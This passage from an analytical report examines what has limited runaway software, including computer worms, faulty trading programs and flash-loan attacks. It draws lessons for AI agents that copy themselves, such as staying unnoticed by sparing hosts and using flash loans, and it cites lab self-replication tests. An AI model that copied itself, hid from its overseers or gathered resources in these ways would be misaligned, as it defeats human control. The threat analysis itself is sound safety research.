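This may have been deliberate. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, agree that the payload did not significantly slow the worm, and they infer that its author understood the trade-off. The code had no significant bugs, so they suspect that he had tested it and could have checked that the damage wouldn't slow the spread. An attacker who knows about the limit can avoid it by doing the damage slowly.

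The security company F-Secure argued that the count of 12,000 was too low, because many machines had corrupted themselves almost instantly, before they became visible, and other firewalls had hidden further infections. If the first point were right, crashes would have contained part of the outbreak. But each copy of the worm sent 20,000 packets before it first tried to write to a disk, and about 78 of these would have reached a telescope covering 1/256 of the internet. A machine that crashed at once was therefore probably never infected. Weaver and Ellis note that Witty could infect only one version of the software and might have crashed older ones. The point about hidden infections is harder to dismiss, because telescopes can't detect traffic that never leaves a company's network.

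Witty stayed small because few machines were vulnerable to it. Kumar and colleagues also found that a subtle error in the worm's search method kept it from ever generating about 10% of all addresses, so roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped by luck. There was little time for patching to reduce the number of infections further, since the flaw had become public only the day before the worm appeared.

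Crashes, filters and repairs all shortened Witty's life, but CAIDA's data cannot separate their effects. The shorter life would have mattered to anyone who wanted to use the infected machines later. The crashes limited the worm, but the machines' owners lost their disks.

### Conficker and the lack of symptoms

Slammer and Witty were obvious within minutes or hours, but most owners of computers infected with Conficker had little reason to look for it. Conficker began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them, although Microsoft had released a patch some weeks before the worm appeared. Its makers could have sent instructions to every infected machine, but its known uses were modest, mainly spam and fake security software in 2009.

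Security firms and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to block the domains that the worm's copies contacted for instructions. This outside intervention cut off the makers' control but left the copies running. Machines stayed infected until someone cleaned or replaced them, and large numbers still carried the worm years later. The total did not grow indefinitely because the worm ran short of new machines to infect and people cleaned infected ones. Neither crashes nor a shortage of bandwidth ended the outbreak.

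Even though Code Red was front-page news, many people didn't know their computers were infected. The number of active infected machines rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell as people went home, and Moore, Shannon and claffy concluded that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Code Red II lay dormant for a day after infecting a machine, so an administrator who noticed the attacks when they began and checked the logs from around that time would have found nothing unusual.

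An infection can evidently last for years if it doesn't bother the machine's owner. A runaway AI agent may therefore be hard to notice by its effects, since an agent that needs its hosts has a reason to keep them working.

### Did harmless payloads keep the damage low?

A rival explanation for the whole record is that most worms did little harm because they weren't programmed to do any, and that the limits on their spread hardly mattered. Slammer supports this explanation, since it reached nearly every machine it could infect but caused a weekend of disruption rather than a mass loss of data. Code Red also fits. Beyond spreading, it defaced web pages and was scheduled to flood a White House website with traffic.

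Witty is the main evidence against the view that worms did limited damage because they lacked destructive payloads. It had a destructive payload, but its damage was limited because very few machines were susceptible. Even at $10,000 per machine, the damage to 12,000 machines would come to $120 million. Slammer also caused considerable harm without a payload, so a worm that lacks one isn't necessarily safe.

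A worm's total damage is its reach multiplied by the damage to each host, and for a long time no fast worm combined wide reach with serious damage to each host, until WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Halstead and Righetti think these were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever, at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Such totals are rough. Code Red had a nearly harmless payload, yet the estimate for it and its successors is $2.6 billion, more than for WannaCry. But if the NotPetya figure is anywhere near right, a destructive payload can make a very large difference.

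WannaCry was stopped from outside before its spread showed any natural limit, so we can't know how far it would have gone. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine and spread mainly within the internal networks of organisations, many of them foreign firms that did business there. It didn't search the internet at random, so a network telescope is of little use for measuring it, and estimates of its cost depend on what the victims lost.

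Halstead and Righetti point to a further limit, the difficulty of developing tools for breaking into systems, which affects how often such worms appear but not how far they spread. They consider this the main technical bottleneck, much harder than the rest of the work. Both worms used Windows break-in tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, within two months of a group called the Shadow Brokers leaking them in April 2017. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems, but better security has since put this out of reach for most of them.

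AI could ease that bottleneck. In a survey for the same report, cybersecurity experts and forecasters considered a scenario in which freely available AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop tools of this quality in three months. Under that scenario, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Each round of the survey had only about twenty respondents, and they disagreed widely on some of the inputs. The median expert did not expect AI to reach that level until 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider this forecast conservative, because AI models became dramatically better at exploiting software flaws in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

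### What the counts leave open

Network telescope data can show roughly how many machines a random-searching worm reached, how quickly it reached them, and whether its growth slowed gradually or stopped abruptly, but very little about what those machines were used for. Moore, Shannon and claffy tried to use registered names to identify the machines that Code Red infected in August. They could classify only about 22%, and more than half had no name on record.

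It is hard to estimate how much harm Slammer would have done with a destructive payload. It would very likely have reached about as many machines, since Witty's gradual disk damage did not slow its spread much, and a copy of Slammer needed only a sixth as many attempts as a copy of Witty to find a new host. But the harm would also have depended on how many owners had backups and how long cash machines or emergency lines stayed down, which packet counts don't measure.

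Payloads can also change after infection. CAIDA pointed out in 2004 that every worm until then had carried a single payload, whereas the operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers under remote control) could easily give their machines new tasks. An AI agent could switch tasks without an operator, so even a complete count of its copies and a full record of their actions so far would not establish an upper limit on the damage.

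## Reports on programs that overloaded their own hosts

Network telescopes show little about what happens inside infected machines. The best evidence for that comes from people who ran the programs or had to fight them. This section uses such reports to describe three early accidents, chosen because each program overloaded or crashed the systems it ran on and the failure was hard to overlook.

### The Xerox worm crashed only its new hosts

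The worm that disabled about a hundred computers at Xerox's research centre was supposed to stay on a few machines overnight. A fault made it crash every new machine it reached, but the pieces already running when the fault appeared still worked. They kept looking for replacements, and nothing limited how many machines each could try. No new copy ran long enough to make another, so the worm had failed completely by the standard of the epidemic models, but it still brought down most of the building's computers.

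Restarting a machine made things worse. Shoch and Hupp report that a restarted computer briefly ran its usual memory test before the worm loaded itself again and crashed it. If nobody had restarted anything, the worm would have run out of machines, because a crashed computer couldn't reach the network and someone had to restart it in person. The centre had a little over a hundred computers of this type, so the worm was probably close to that limit when the researchers sent their stop message.

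Shoch and Hupp later found other ways for a worm to grow too large. For example, if a break in the cable split the network, the pieces on each side replaced the ones they could no longer reach, and after the repair there were twice as many as intended. The researchers made the pieces exchange more information, so that a piece that kept missing the others' reports would treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew its limits. After the early tests, the worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them on purpose, in one case after more than a month. Shoch and Hupp admit that they never fully understood the unstable behaviour, but they understood it well enough to prevent it.

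### CHRISTMA EXEC clogged the mail

In December 1987 a Christmas greeting program called CHRISTMA EXEC spread by email among the mainframe computers of universities and IBM. It displayed a Christmas tree and a message. Meanwhile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, it searched the recipient's files for address lists and mailed itself to the addresses it found. It spread only when recipients chose to run it, so its speed depended on how quickly people opened their mail.

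Ducklin (2022) writes in *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm* that the worm temporarily overwhelmed the main mainframe networks of the day just by using up their bandwidth. It didn't delete or scramble any files. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003), who worked at IBM, also write that it clogged networks worldwide.

A greeting card program could overload a network because it sent copies to the whole address list of each person who ran it. If fifty people in an office have each other on their address lists and all run the program, the network has to carry 50 × 49 = 2,450 copies, although 49 copies from the first person would have reached everyone. The load grows with the square of the size of the group, and copies sent to people who never open the greeting add to it.

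The clogged mail was much harder to ignore than the tree on the screen, which was easy to notice but looked like a joke from a friend.

It is less clear whether the clogging also slowed the program's spread, as Slammer's traffic later slowed Slammer. The program's route is disputed. In the comments on Ducklin's article on the Sophos website, one reader recalled that it started inside IBM. Ducklin thought it had started at a German university and reached IBM last, but he said he was going by received wisdom and still had to check. Without an agreed starting point, nobody can draw a growth curve showing where the spread slowed.

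### How the Morris worm checked for other copies

The Morris worm of 2 November 1988 is much better documented, because programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed its code within two days. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote it. It could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with certain versions of Unix. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, infers from the design that it was supposed to spread to as many machines as possible and run on them indefinitely without anyone noticing. One copy per machine would have been enough, and the worm contained a check that seems intended to limit the number of copies.

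Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* explains that, in the reconstructed code, a new copy of the worm checked for an older one on the same computer only after it was running and had made its first attempt to infect another machine. If it found one, the two in effect tossed a coin, and the loser marked itself to quit. One new copy in seven skipped this check and stayed for good. Retellings often say, incorrectly, that the worm checked whether each machine was already infected before copying itself there, and copied itself regardless one time in seven.

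Nobody knows why Morris included that exception. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, suggests he may have feared that if every copy obeyed the check, an administrator could install a fake copy that made all the others quit. Seeley guesses that it was a precaution in case the older copy had frozen. Spafford calls the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload, but Seeley lists it as one of several causes.

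A copy that lost the toss also didn't quit at once. It first had to get through a good deal of password guessing, and it kept attacking other machines in the meantime. New copies didn't inherit their parent's record of which machines already had the worm, so they kept attacking the machine they had just come from.

The check, the one mechanism that could have reduced the overload, also failed more often as a machine got busier. If a new copy couldn't complete the exchange with the older one, it kept running as if it were the only copy and never took part in the check again. The load must also have slowed the password guessing, so copies that lost the check took longer to quit.

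### How the copies piled up

Suppose that 20 new copies arrive on a machine every hour. Under the one-in-seven rule, about three of them never quit, so about three permanent copies accumulate per hour. For each of the other 17 arrivals, either the newcomer or an older copy has to quit. Suppose also that quitting takes two hours, though the real time varied with the machine and its load.

| Hours since first infection | Permanent copies | Losers still running | Total |
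|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| 6 | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| 12 | 34 | 34 | 69 |
| 24 | 69 | 34 | 103 |

Without the one-in-seven rule, each of the 20 arrivals per hour would produce a loser, and the number of copies would level off at about 40. With the rule, the number keeps growing until the machine becomes unusable, however fast it is. The rule makes no difference to the total during the first two hours, because the losers are still running too.

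Twenty an hour is a reasonable estimate for attacks from outside an organisation. Spafford's chronology records 210 attempts in 12 hours (about 18 an hour) at the University of Pennsylvania, where no machine was susceptible, and more than 225 in seven and a half hours (about 30 an hour) on one machine at the University of Chicago.

But real machines filled up much faster than the table suggests. The main computer of Utah's computer science department was infected by the worm at 20:49 Pacific time. Seeley tracked its load average, the number of jobs waiting for the processor, averaged over a minute. The load was normally between 0.5 and 2 in the evening, and a load of 5 made the machine noticeably slow. The load reached 5 after 32 minutes and 16 after 72 minutes. After 77 minutes the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and nobody could use it.

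At the rate assumed in the table, collecting 100 copies would have taken about 23 hours. If all 100 processes were copies of the worm, they must have arrived at nearly 80 per hour, even if every copy stayed. Most of them probably came from inside the university. Orman notes that in some organisations all the infected machines seemed to be attacking each other, so the number of attacks grew with the square of the number of machines, like the mail in the CHRISTMA example.

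An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed all the copies on the Utah machine at 22:20. Twenty-one minutes later the load was at 27, higher than in the first hour, and he shut the machine down. After the restart the load reached 37, although he was killing copies continuously. A person removing copies by hand can't keep up if new ones arrive faster, and restarting the machine failed for the same reason.

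### The overload gave the worm away

The worm reached a gateway machine at Berkeley at 22:04 Eastern time. Two staff members, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley, discovered it shortly afterwards because the machine was unusually busy. By 23:40, about an hour and a half after the worm arrived, their group had worked out two of the ways it got in and was switching off network services as a precaution. That was quick for a kind of program that most administrators had never seen.

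When Berkeley noticed the worm, it had been spreading for about five hours by Spafford's chronology or about one hour by Seeley's. Spafford says it was running at Cornell at 17:00 Eastern time and infected a machine at MIT at 18:00. Seeley also gives 18:00 for MIT, but in Pacific time, which is 21:00 Eastern. They agree about Berkeley and Utah, so one of them probably forgot to convert the earliest times.

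Either way, people noticed the Morris worm in time to respond, which they could not have done with Slammer. The worm still spread well beyond its first hosts. A new copy started attacking other computers before it checked for another copy on the same machine, and the Utah machine ran for 77 minutes before it crashed. That was much too late for host crashes alone to end the outbreak.

The overload slowed the worm in places. Princeton's main computer crashed with a load of 68, which stopped it from infecting other machines. On another machine at Utah, Seeley found 86 sets of leftover files from five and a half hours of attacks. The worm left such files behind when a machine took more than 30 seconds to build the new copy, so the overload had apparently made this machine too slow for the worm to install itself reliably, but it had also made the machine useless to its owners.

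The worm deleted no files except its own, so this loss of service was most of the damage. The loss also affected machines that the worm never entered. The number of attacks on mail programs caused email to fail across large parts of the internet, which Orman regards as the most disruptive effect.

### The overload also held up the cure

Administrators warned each other by email. At 05:54 on 3 November, Keith Bostic at Berkeley emailed a warning with a first patch. The worm had reached Purdue University at about 04:00. When Spafford found it there at 07:30, the machines were so overloaded that he couldn't read his mail, including Bostic's message. He read it at 08:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then. His message took almost 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland.

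An earlier warning was even less effective. At 03:34 Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, anonymously posted brief instructions for stopping the worm. Spafford says they failed to get through for well over 24 hours because of the load on machines and networks. Seeley says they were stuck for almost two days at a mail gateway that its operators had shut down to fight the worm. If Seeley is right, the defenders themselves blocked the instructions, and the overload was only an indirect cause.

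The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military network and the research network for almost a day, and many sites disconnected themselves. Disconnecting protected those sites from reinfection but also kept them from receiving the patches. Some delays had nothing to do with the load. An improved set of patches from Berkeley was corrupted on the way, and a mailer error kept Purdue's explanation of one flaw from leaving the campus.

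Purdue confirmed a simple way of preventing infection at about 21:20 on 3 November, roughly 23 hours after Berkeley noticed the load. The visible symptoms thus prompted a very early response, but they couldn't make it finish early. Spafford thinks the internet's openness helped defeat the worm as well as spread it, and he argues against restricting communication. Participants in a government review on 8 November credited the outbreak's quick end almost entirely to informal contacts between Unix experts. There was no formal system for handling such an emergency.

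### How many machines the worm infected

Nobody counted the infected machines, and published estimates differ. Spafford wrote in his first report that the worm had affected less than 5% of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet, or fewer than 3,000. In 2003 he cited "some estimates" of 3,000 to 6,000, or 5% to 10%. Orman gives a figure of at least 5%, and Seeley, writing soon after the event, said only "hundreds or thousands".

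The total of 60,000 was itself approximate. Logged attempts don't show how many machines were infected either, since the 210 attempts at Pennsylvania produced no infections. Administrators at the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them, but a badly hit site isn't representative of the whole internet. The worm also removed its own files, and crashes made some of the recorded times unreliable.

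The number of susceptible machines matters more for the question of limits, and nobody knows it. If there were 4,000 and the worm reached nearly all of them, it stopped spreading because it ran out of hosts, and the overload hardly mattered. If there were 20,000, the overload and the response it provoked may have protected most of them. Orman asks whether there were vulnerable machines that the worm didn't find, and notes that nobody ever mapped its progress.

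The reports are good evidence of how a program overloads its hosts, because several teams read the same code and the records from Utah are consistent with it. They can't show how often programs have this kind of flaw, because nobody at Utah would have had a reason to record the load every twenty minutes if the worm had kept to one copy per machine.

### A Morris worm without the mistake

If Morris had made the check work, each machine would have run only one copy of the worm. A single busy copy adds about one job to the load average, so the evening load on the Utah machine would have reached 3 at most, which is below the level users notice. Without a noticeable slowdown, Berkeley would not have had the clue that led to the discovery.

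The worm would still have left odd messages in log files. Someone would probably have read them eventually, but the attempts logged at Pennsylvania were found only when people went back to the logs later. The worm might have reached most of the susceptible machines if it had had days instead of hours to spread.

Without the overload, the worm would have done far less immediate damage, since the overload was most of the harm. The danger would have been in what came next. Spafford points out that the program had room to carry 20 files but used only three, which led people to speculate that a larger version would follow. He found no evidence of one. Conficker, a laterworm, did not overload its hosts and stayed on millions of machines for years without bothering their owners.

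Always obeying the check would have made the worm quieter, but also easier to stop once someone understood it. If Spafford is right about the one-in-seven rule, Morris accepted some duplicate copies so that defenders couldn't switch the worm off with a fake one. Orman raises a similar doubt about worms whose copies coordinate with each other, because defenders might detect or corrupt their messages. The Xerox researchers used such a message to stop their own worm.

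These cases suggest that crashes limit the damage only if they result from a design error that the program can't notice or correct. The Morris worm couldn't measure the load it caused, and Morris couldn't control it after releasing it. The Xerox researchers could correct their worm between runs, and the crashes ended. Witty's author seems to have paced the damage so that it wouldn't stop the worm from spreading. Even an uncorrected error may not limit the damage, because the crash can come too late, as it did at Utah, or hit the wrong machines, as it did at Xerox.

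An AI agent can read a load average as easily as Forys could, and some AI replicas in laboratory tests avoid reinfecting a host. That would prevent the Morris worm's mistake of repeatedly reinfecting hosts, but not necessarily the other programs' failures. A copy of CHRISTMA EXEC that checked its own host would have found little wrong, because the combined traffic of all the copies caused the trouble. The pieces of the Xerox worm did check on each other, but they still multiplied after a break in the cable because the pieces on each side wrongly treated those on the other side as dead.

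## Investigations of runaway trading and the limit set by capital

A faulty trading program doesn't copy itself, and it rarely harms the computer it runs on. What it uses up is its owner's money.

A program loses money whenever it buys for more than it can sell for. Even in a quiet market, sellers ask slightly more than buyers offer, so a program that buys and sells for no reason pays the difference every time. If it trades heavily, its buying also raises prices and its selling lowers them, and its owner loses more when selling the unwanted shares. The loss on a single trade is usually small, but a computer can make more than a thousand trades per second.

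### What stands behind an order

In 2012, American share trades settled three business days after the deal. Because payment wasn't due until then, a program could buy far more shares in a morning than its owner could pay for with the cash it had.

A firm's capital, or equity, is what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid all its debts. Capital absorbs losses first. Credit lets the firm hold positions much larger than its capital, as long as lenders expect it to survive. A clearing house steps in between buyer and seller and owes each what the other promised, even if one of them fails. It protects itself by collecting deposits, called margin, from its member firms, and by making them pay into a shared fund that covers the debts of a member that fails.

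Because of this guarantee, traders don't need to check who is on the other side of a deal, and they have little reason to refuse orders from a program that has gone wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The fullest account of its accident on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

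The program at fault was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had formerly switched on the old function. When customer orders with that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old function started and kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares traded.

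The router sent millions of orders in 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders. These orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The SEC's press release (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, not trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

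That works out to about 1,500 trades per second with an average loss of $115 each, or a little over $10 million a minute. Popper (2012) reported the same rate in the New York Times the next day, based on Knight's first estimate of $440 million. This rate is an average, and part of the loss came after the program had stopped. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount, according to a news report that Infowarrior reposted as *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*.

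Knight had warnings before it lost any money. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position build up in one account, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't block orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

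The symptoms were obvious. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. As with the Morris worm, people could see that something was wrong long before they knew what to switch off.

### Capital did not stop the program

Staff stopped the orders from Knight's program at about 10:15, before the losses had used up the firm's capital. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report, gives its equity a month before the accident as $1,497 million. The final loss before tax was $457.6 million, or 31% of that, according to the firm's *Form 10-K* for the year. At a loss of $10 million a minute, the equity would have lasted almost two and a half hours, until shortly before noon.

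Some of the equity was goodwill and other intangible assets, which could not have been used to pay bills. The remaining $1,064 million would have lasted until about 11:15. These times assume a constant loss rate, which is unlikely, but the margin is wide enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption.

Cash was a more pressing problem. Knight had $365 million in cash at the end of June, less than it lost. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than four times its equity. Because Knight cleared most of its own trades, it had to finance these positions and provide the margin itself. Knight Capital Group (2012) later described a loss of confidence among customers and trading partners and a liquidity crisis that threatened its survival. According to a Bloomberg report, reposted as MasterFeeds' *Knight Survives Another Day With Short-Term Financing* (2012), the firm had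 until the close of business on 6 August, the day the trades were due to settle. That day, a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company.

The accident nearly destroyed Knight even though two-thirds of its equity remained, but the financial pressure came after the last faulty order. It is less clear how close the firm came to the regulatory minimum, below which a broker must stop doing business. The SEC's order mentions "significant net capital problems", while Knight stated that its brokers had met the requirement at all times.

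Knight was also lucky that its purchases and sales nearly balanced. If the whole market had fallen by 10% before Knight could close its positions, it would have lost only about $35 million more, compared with $665 million if the program had only bought.

Knight's capital limited the loss it could bear, but the router didn't check its orders against that capital. It could have kept trading after the firm was insolvent, until someone inside or outside Knight cut it off. Capital limits a program's trading only if the owner makes the program check it before each order, and an SEC rule already required brokers to have such a control. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but hadn't linked it to order entry. At the average pace, the positions passed $2 million in less than a second. If Knight had lost 7% on a $2 million position, the same percentage it lost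 on the full position, the accident would have cost about $140,000.

Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit. In October 2011 the firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight corrected that fault, but the SEC found that it didn't check whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

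### HanMag and the losses beyond its capital

HanMag Securities, a small futures broker in South Korea, lost more money than it had. On 12 December 2013 an employee preparing its trading program for the day entered a formula that divided by zero instead of by 365. The program then had no proper limits on the prices it would accept. Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* gives an example in which the program offered to sell an option for 0.51 points when it could have got 32.5.

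The firm lost 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, more than twice its equity of 20 billion won, according to Song (2014) in *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. The program made about 37,900 trades before an employee noticed the mistake and stopped it by unplugging the computer, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Finger Slip Causes Hundreds of Trillions to Vanish*.

| | Knight Capital | HanMag |
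|---|---|---|
| Time the program ran | 45 minutes | 143 seconds |
| Loss | $460 million | 46.2 billion won (about $41 million) |
| Average loss per minute | $10 million | 19 billion won (about $17 million) |
| Average loss per trade | $115 | about $1,070 |
| Equity beforehand | $1,497 million | 20 billion won |
| Loss as a share of equity | 31% | 231% |
| Time to use up the equity at the average rate | 2 hours 26 minutes | 62 seconds |

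HanMag was a much smaller firm than Knight but lost money faster. At the average rate of loss, its equity was gone after about a minute, and the program traded for another 80 seconds with money HanMag didn't have. Capital limited the loss to HanMag's owners, who could lose only what they had put in, but it didn't limit the total loss.

The clearing system bore the rest of the loss. HanMag asked for a delay in settlement, but the Korea Exchange, which owned the clearing house, paid HanMag's counterparties the next day from a joint compensation fund. Accounts differ on whose money this was. Yoon (2015) writes that the exchange covered the loss from its reserves for emergency settlements. *Risk*, a trade magazine, reported in *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* that every member of the derivatives platform lost part of its contribution to the default fund and that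 the exchange paid nothing. Song also says that the clearing house did not use its own funds, so the reserves Yoon describes were probably the fund that members had paid into.

*Korea trading error prompts global clearing house review* describes how firms that had nothing to do with the error paid for it and then had to top up the fund. ISDA, an association of derivatives dealers, told the exchange that a clearing house should put up a meaningful amount of its own capital, to be used before other members' contributions. In 2023 South Korea's Supreme Court confirmed the exchange's claim to 41.1 billion won from the estate of HanMag, which is bankrupt and can pay only from its remaining assets.

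Money lost in a trading accident still exists, unlike the data on a wiped disk. Most of the firms that gained from HanMag's error gave the money back. One hedge fund kept its gain of about 36 billion won, and the courts refused to make it repay because they weren't convinced that it had knowingly exploited the mistake. Since one trader's loss is largely another's gain, the damage to the economy as a whole is smaller than the headline figures for trading accidents. The lasting harm is to the firm that fails, its creditors and anyone who stops trusting the market.

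The risk of losing their capital should make owners careful, but HanMag's default suggests that this incentive weakens as the capital runs down. Owners with little left to lose keep the gains from a gamble, while the clearing system bears most of the losses. PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025) quotes a Korea Exchange executive as saying that the firm was already short of capital, that its managers had urged traders to put profit ahead of the risk rules, and that it was one of the few participants without an automated kill switch.

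After the accident, South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced price bands for derivatives orders and gave the exchange the power to cancel trades that threatened settlement (*Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions*, 2014). Under the final rules, the exchange could reject orders more than 1% to 5% away from the last trade, depending on the product. The exchange also introduced a kill switch that member firms could ask it to use. The price band would probably have helped HanMag more, because it applies to each order as it arrives. To use the switch, someone would have had to notice the fault and contact the exchange within 143 seconds.

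### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down on the day, fell by another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly investigated this "Flash Crash". The summary of their final report, reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), traces the fall to a large investor that used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

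The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule works if high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-speed traders passing the same contracts back and forth, and their trading made the program sell faster.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., it sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the same period, all the long-term investors who were selling sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those who were buying took only 50,000. Traders who normally hold contracts only briefly had to absorb the remaining 30,000, but many participants withdrew. In a fund that tracks the same index, standing orders to buy had dropped to a quarter of their morning level.

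At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's own safety system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Drum (2010), in *What caused flash crash*, quotes the official finding that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for most people to make a decision, but it was long enough for buy orders to build up. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though a single event can't rule out that buyers would have returned anyway.

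The sell program continued after the pause until 2:51, selling the other 40,000 contracts, more than half of its order, as prices recovered. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the seller argued that its trade could not have caused the fall because the market had rallied while it was selling. That argument doesn't account for the first 13 minutes, but the later sales do show that the market could absorb such selling when buyers were present.

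Several limits applied that afternoon. The program was self-limiting because it had a fixed order to complete, a limit Knight's program lacked because it had lost its counter. The shortage of buyers was also self-limiting in principle, since nobody can sell without a buyer, but in practice the price collapses before the buyers run out completely, and that collapse is the damage. Similarly, the network links that Slammer filled slowed the worm but also cut off other users. The pause was an outside stop, even though it worked automatically, because the exchange had installed it to interrupt falls of this kind.

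The crisis then spread to individual shares, where some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel the trades made at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Cancellation can undo part of the loss, at the expense of whoever profited on the other side, but it comes too late to stop a program.

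No firm can count on exchanges to cancel its faulty trades. In August 2013, a faulty Goldman Sachs program placed over a million options trades in 20 minutes. The broker Themis Trading (2013) complained that exchanges were going to cancel those trades, whereas Knight had to stand by its own. The loss from a faulty program can therefore depend on the cancellation rules of the market it trades in, as well as on its owner's capital.

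### Flash loans and trading without capital

Knight's positions were more than four times its equity, and ordinary lenders would eventually have refused to finance more. But decentralised finance offers loans and trading through programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and a trader there can borrow millions of dollars with almost no money of their own.

*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains how flash loans work. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none does. The borrower takes out a flash loan, trades with the money and repays it within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain reverses every step, including the loan itself. The lender therefore runs no risk of default, apart from flaws in the software, and doesn't need collateral.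 Ordinary loans on decentralized finance (DeFi) platforms require the borrower to deposit assets worth 125% to 150% of the loan.

The only limit on the size of a flash loan is the amount in the lender's pool. In September 2020 the largest pool, run by the platform Aave, held more than $1 billion and charged 0.09% per loan. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September of that year. Most served ordinary purposes such as arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets). One trader borrowed about $2 million and made $16,000.

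Others used flash loans to take money from lenders on other platforms. Qin and colleagues studied two attacks from February 2020, each begun with a flash loan of between $2 million and $3 million. The first cost $132 in transaction fees and made about $350,000, and the second cost $119 and made about $635,000. In the first attack, the lenders lost nearly twice as much as the attacker gained. Qin and colleagues calculated that better-chosen amounts would have raised the profits to about $830,000 and $1.1 million.

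Later attacks were much larger. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven related to flash loans between October 2020 and April 2022, with losses of $24 million to $200 million each and $647 million in total. The attacker's own capital barely limited these losses. They were limited instead by the money available in the lending pools and the funds that the victims had on their platforms. An AI agent would not need much capital to start with, though whether it could earn or steal money in these ways is a separate question.

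Flash loans would not have made Knight's accident worse, however. If a program loses money on its trades and its owner doesn't make up the difference, it can't repay the loan, so the blockchain reverses the trades and the owner loses little more than the fees. Flash loans remove the capital limit only for a program that ends each transaction with enough to repay, whether it earned the money or took it from someone else.

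## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves

The owner's money limits how much damage a faulty trading program can do, but an AI agent that copies itself onto other people's machines runs on their hardware and electricity. To do this, the agent has to break into a machine, copy itself there and give the copy a language model to run on.

Researchers first tested the abilities an agent needs to copy itself one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate tasks for obtaining resources, copying model weights, setting up a model on new hardware and staying there. The agents worked in a sealed-off environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds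 of task, where a pass required only one success in ten attempts. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score 52% (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). Passing each step separately also doesn't show that an agent can do them all in a row.

Two experiments in 2026 required agents to complete the whole sequence. Both gave the agents weak targets and no opposition, so the results show what an agent can do when nobody resists.

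### A week on a closed network

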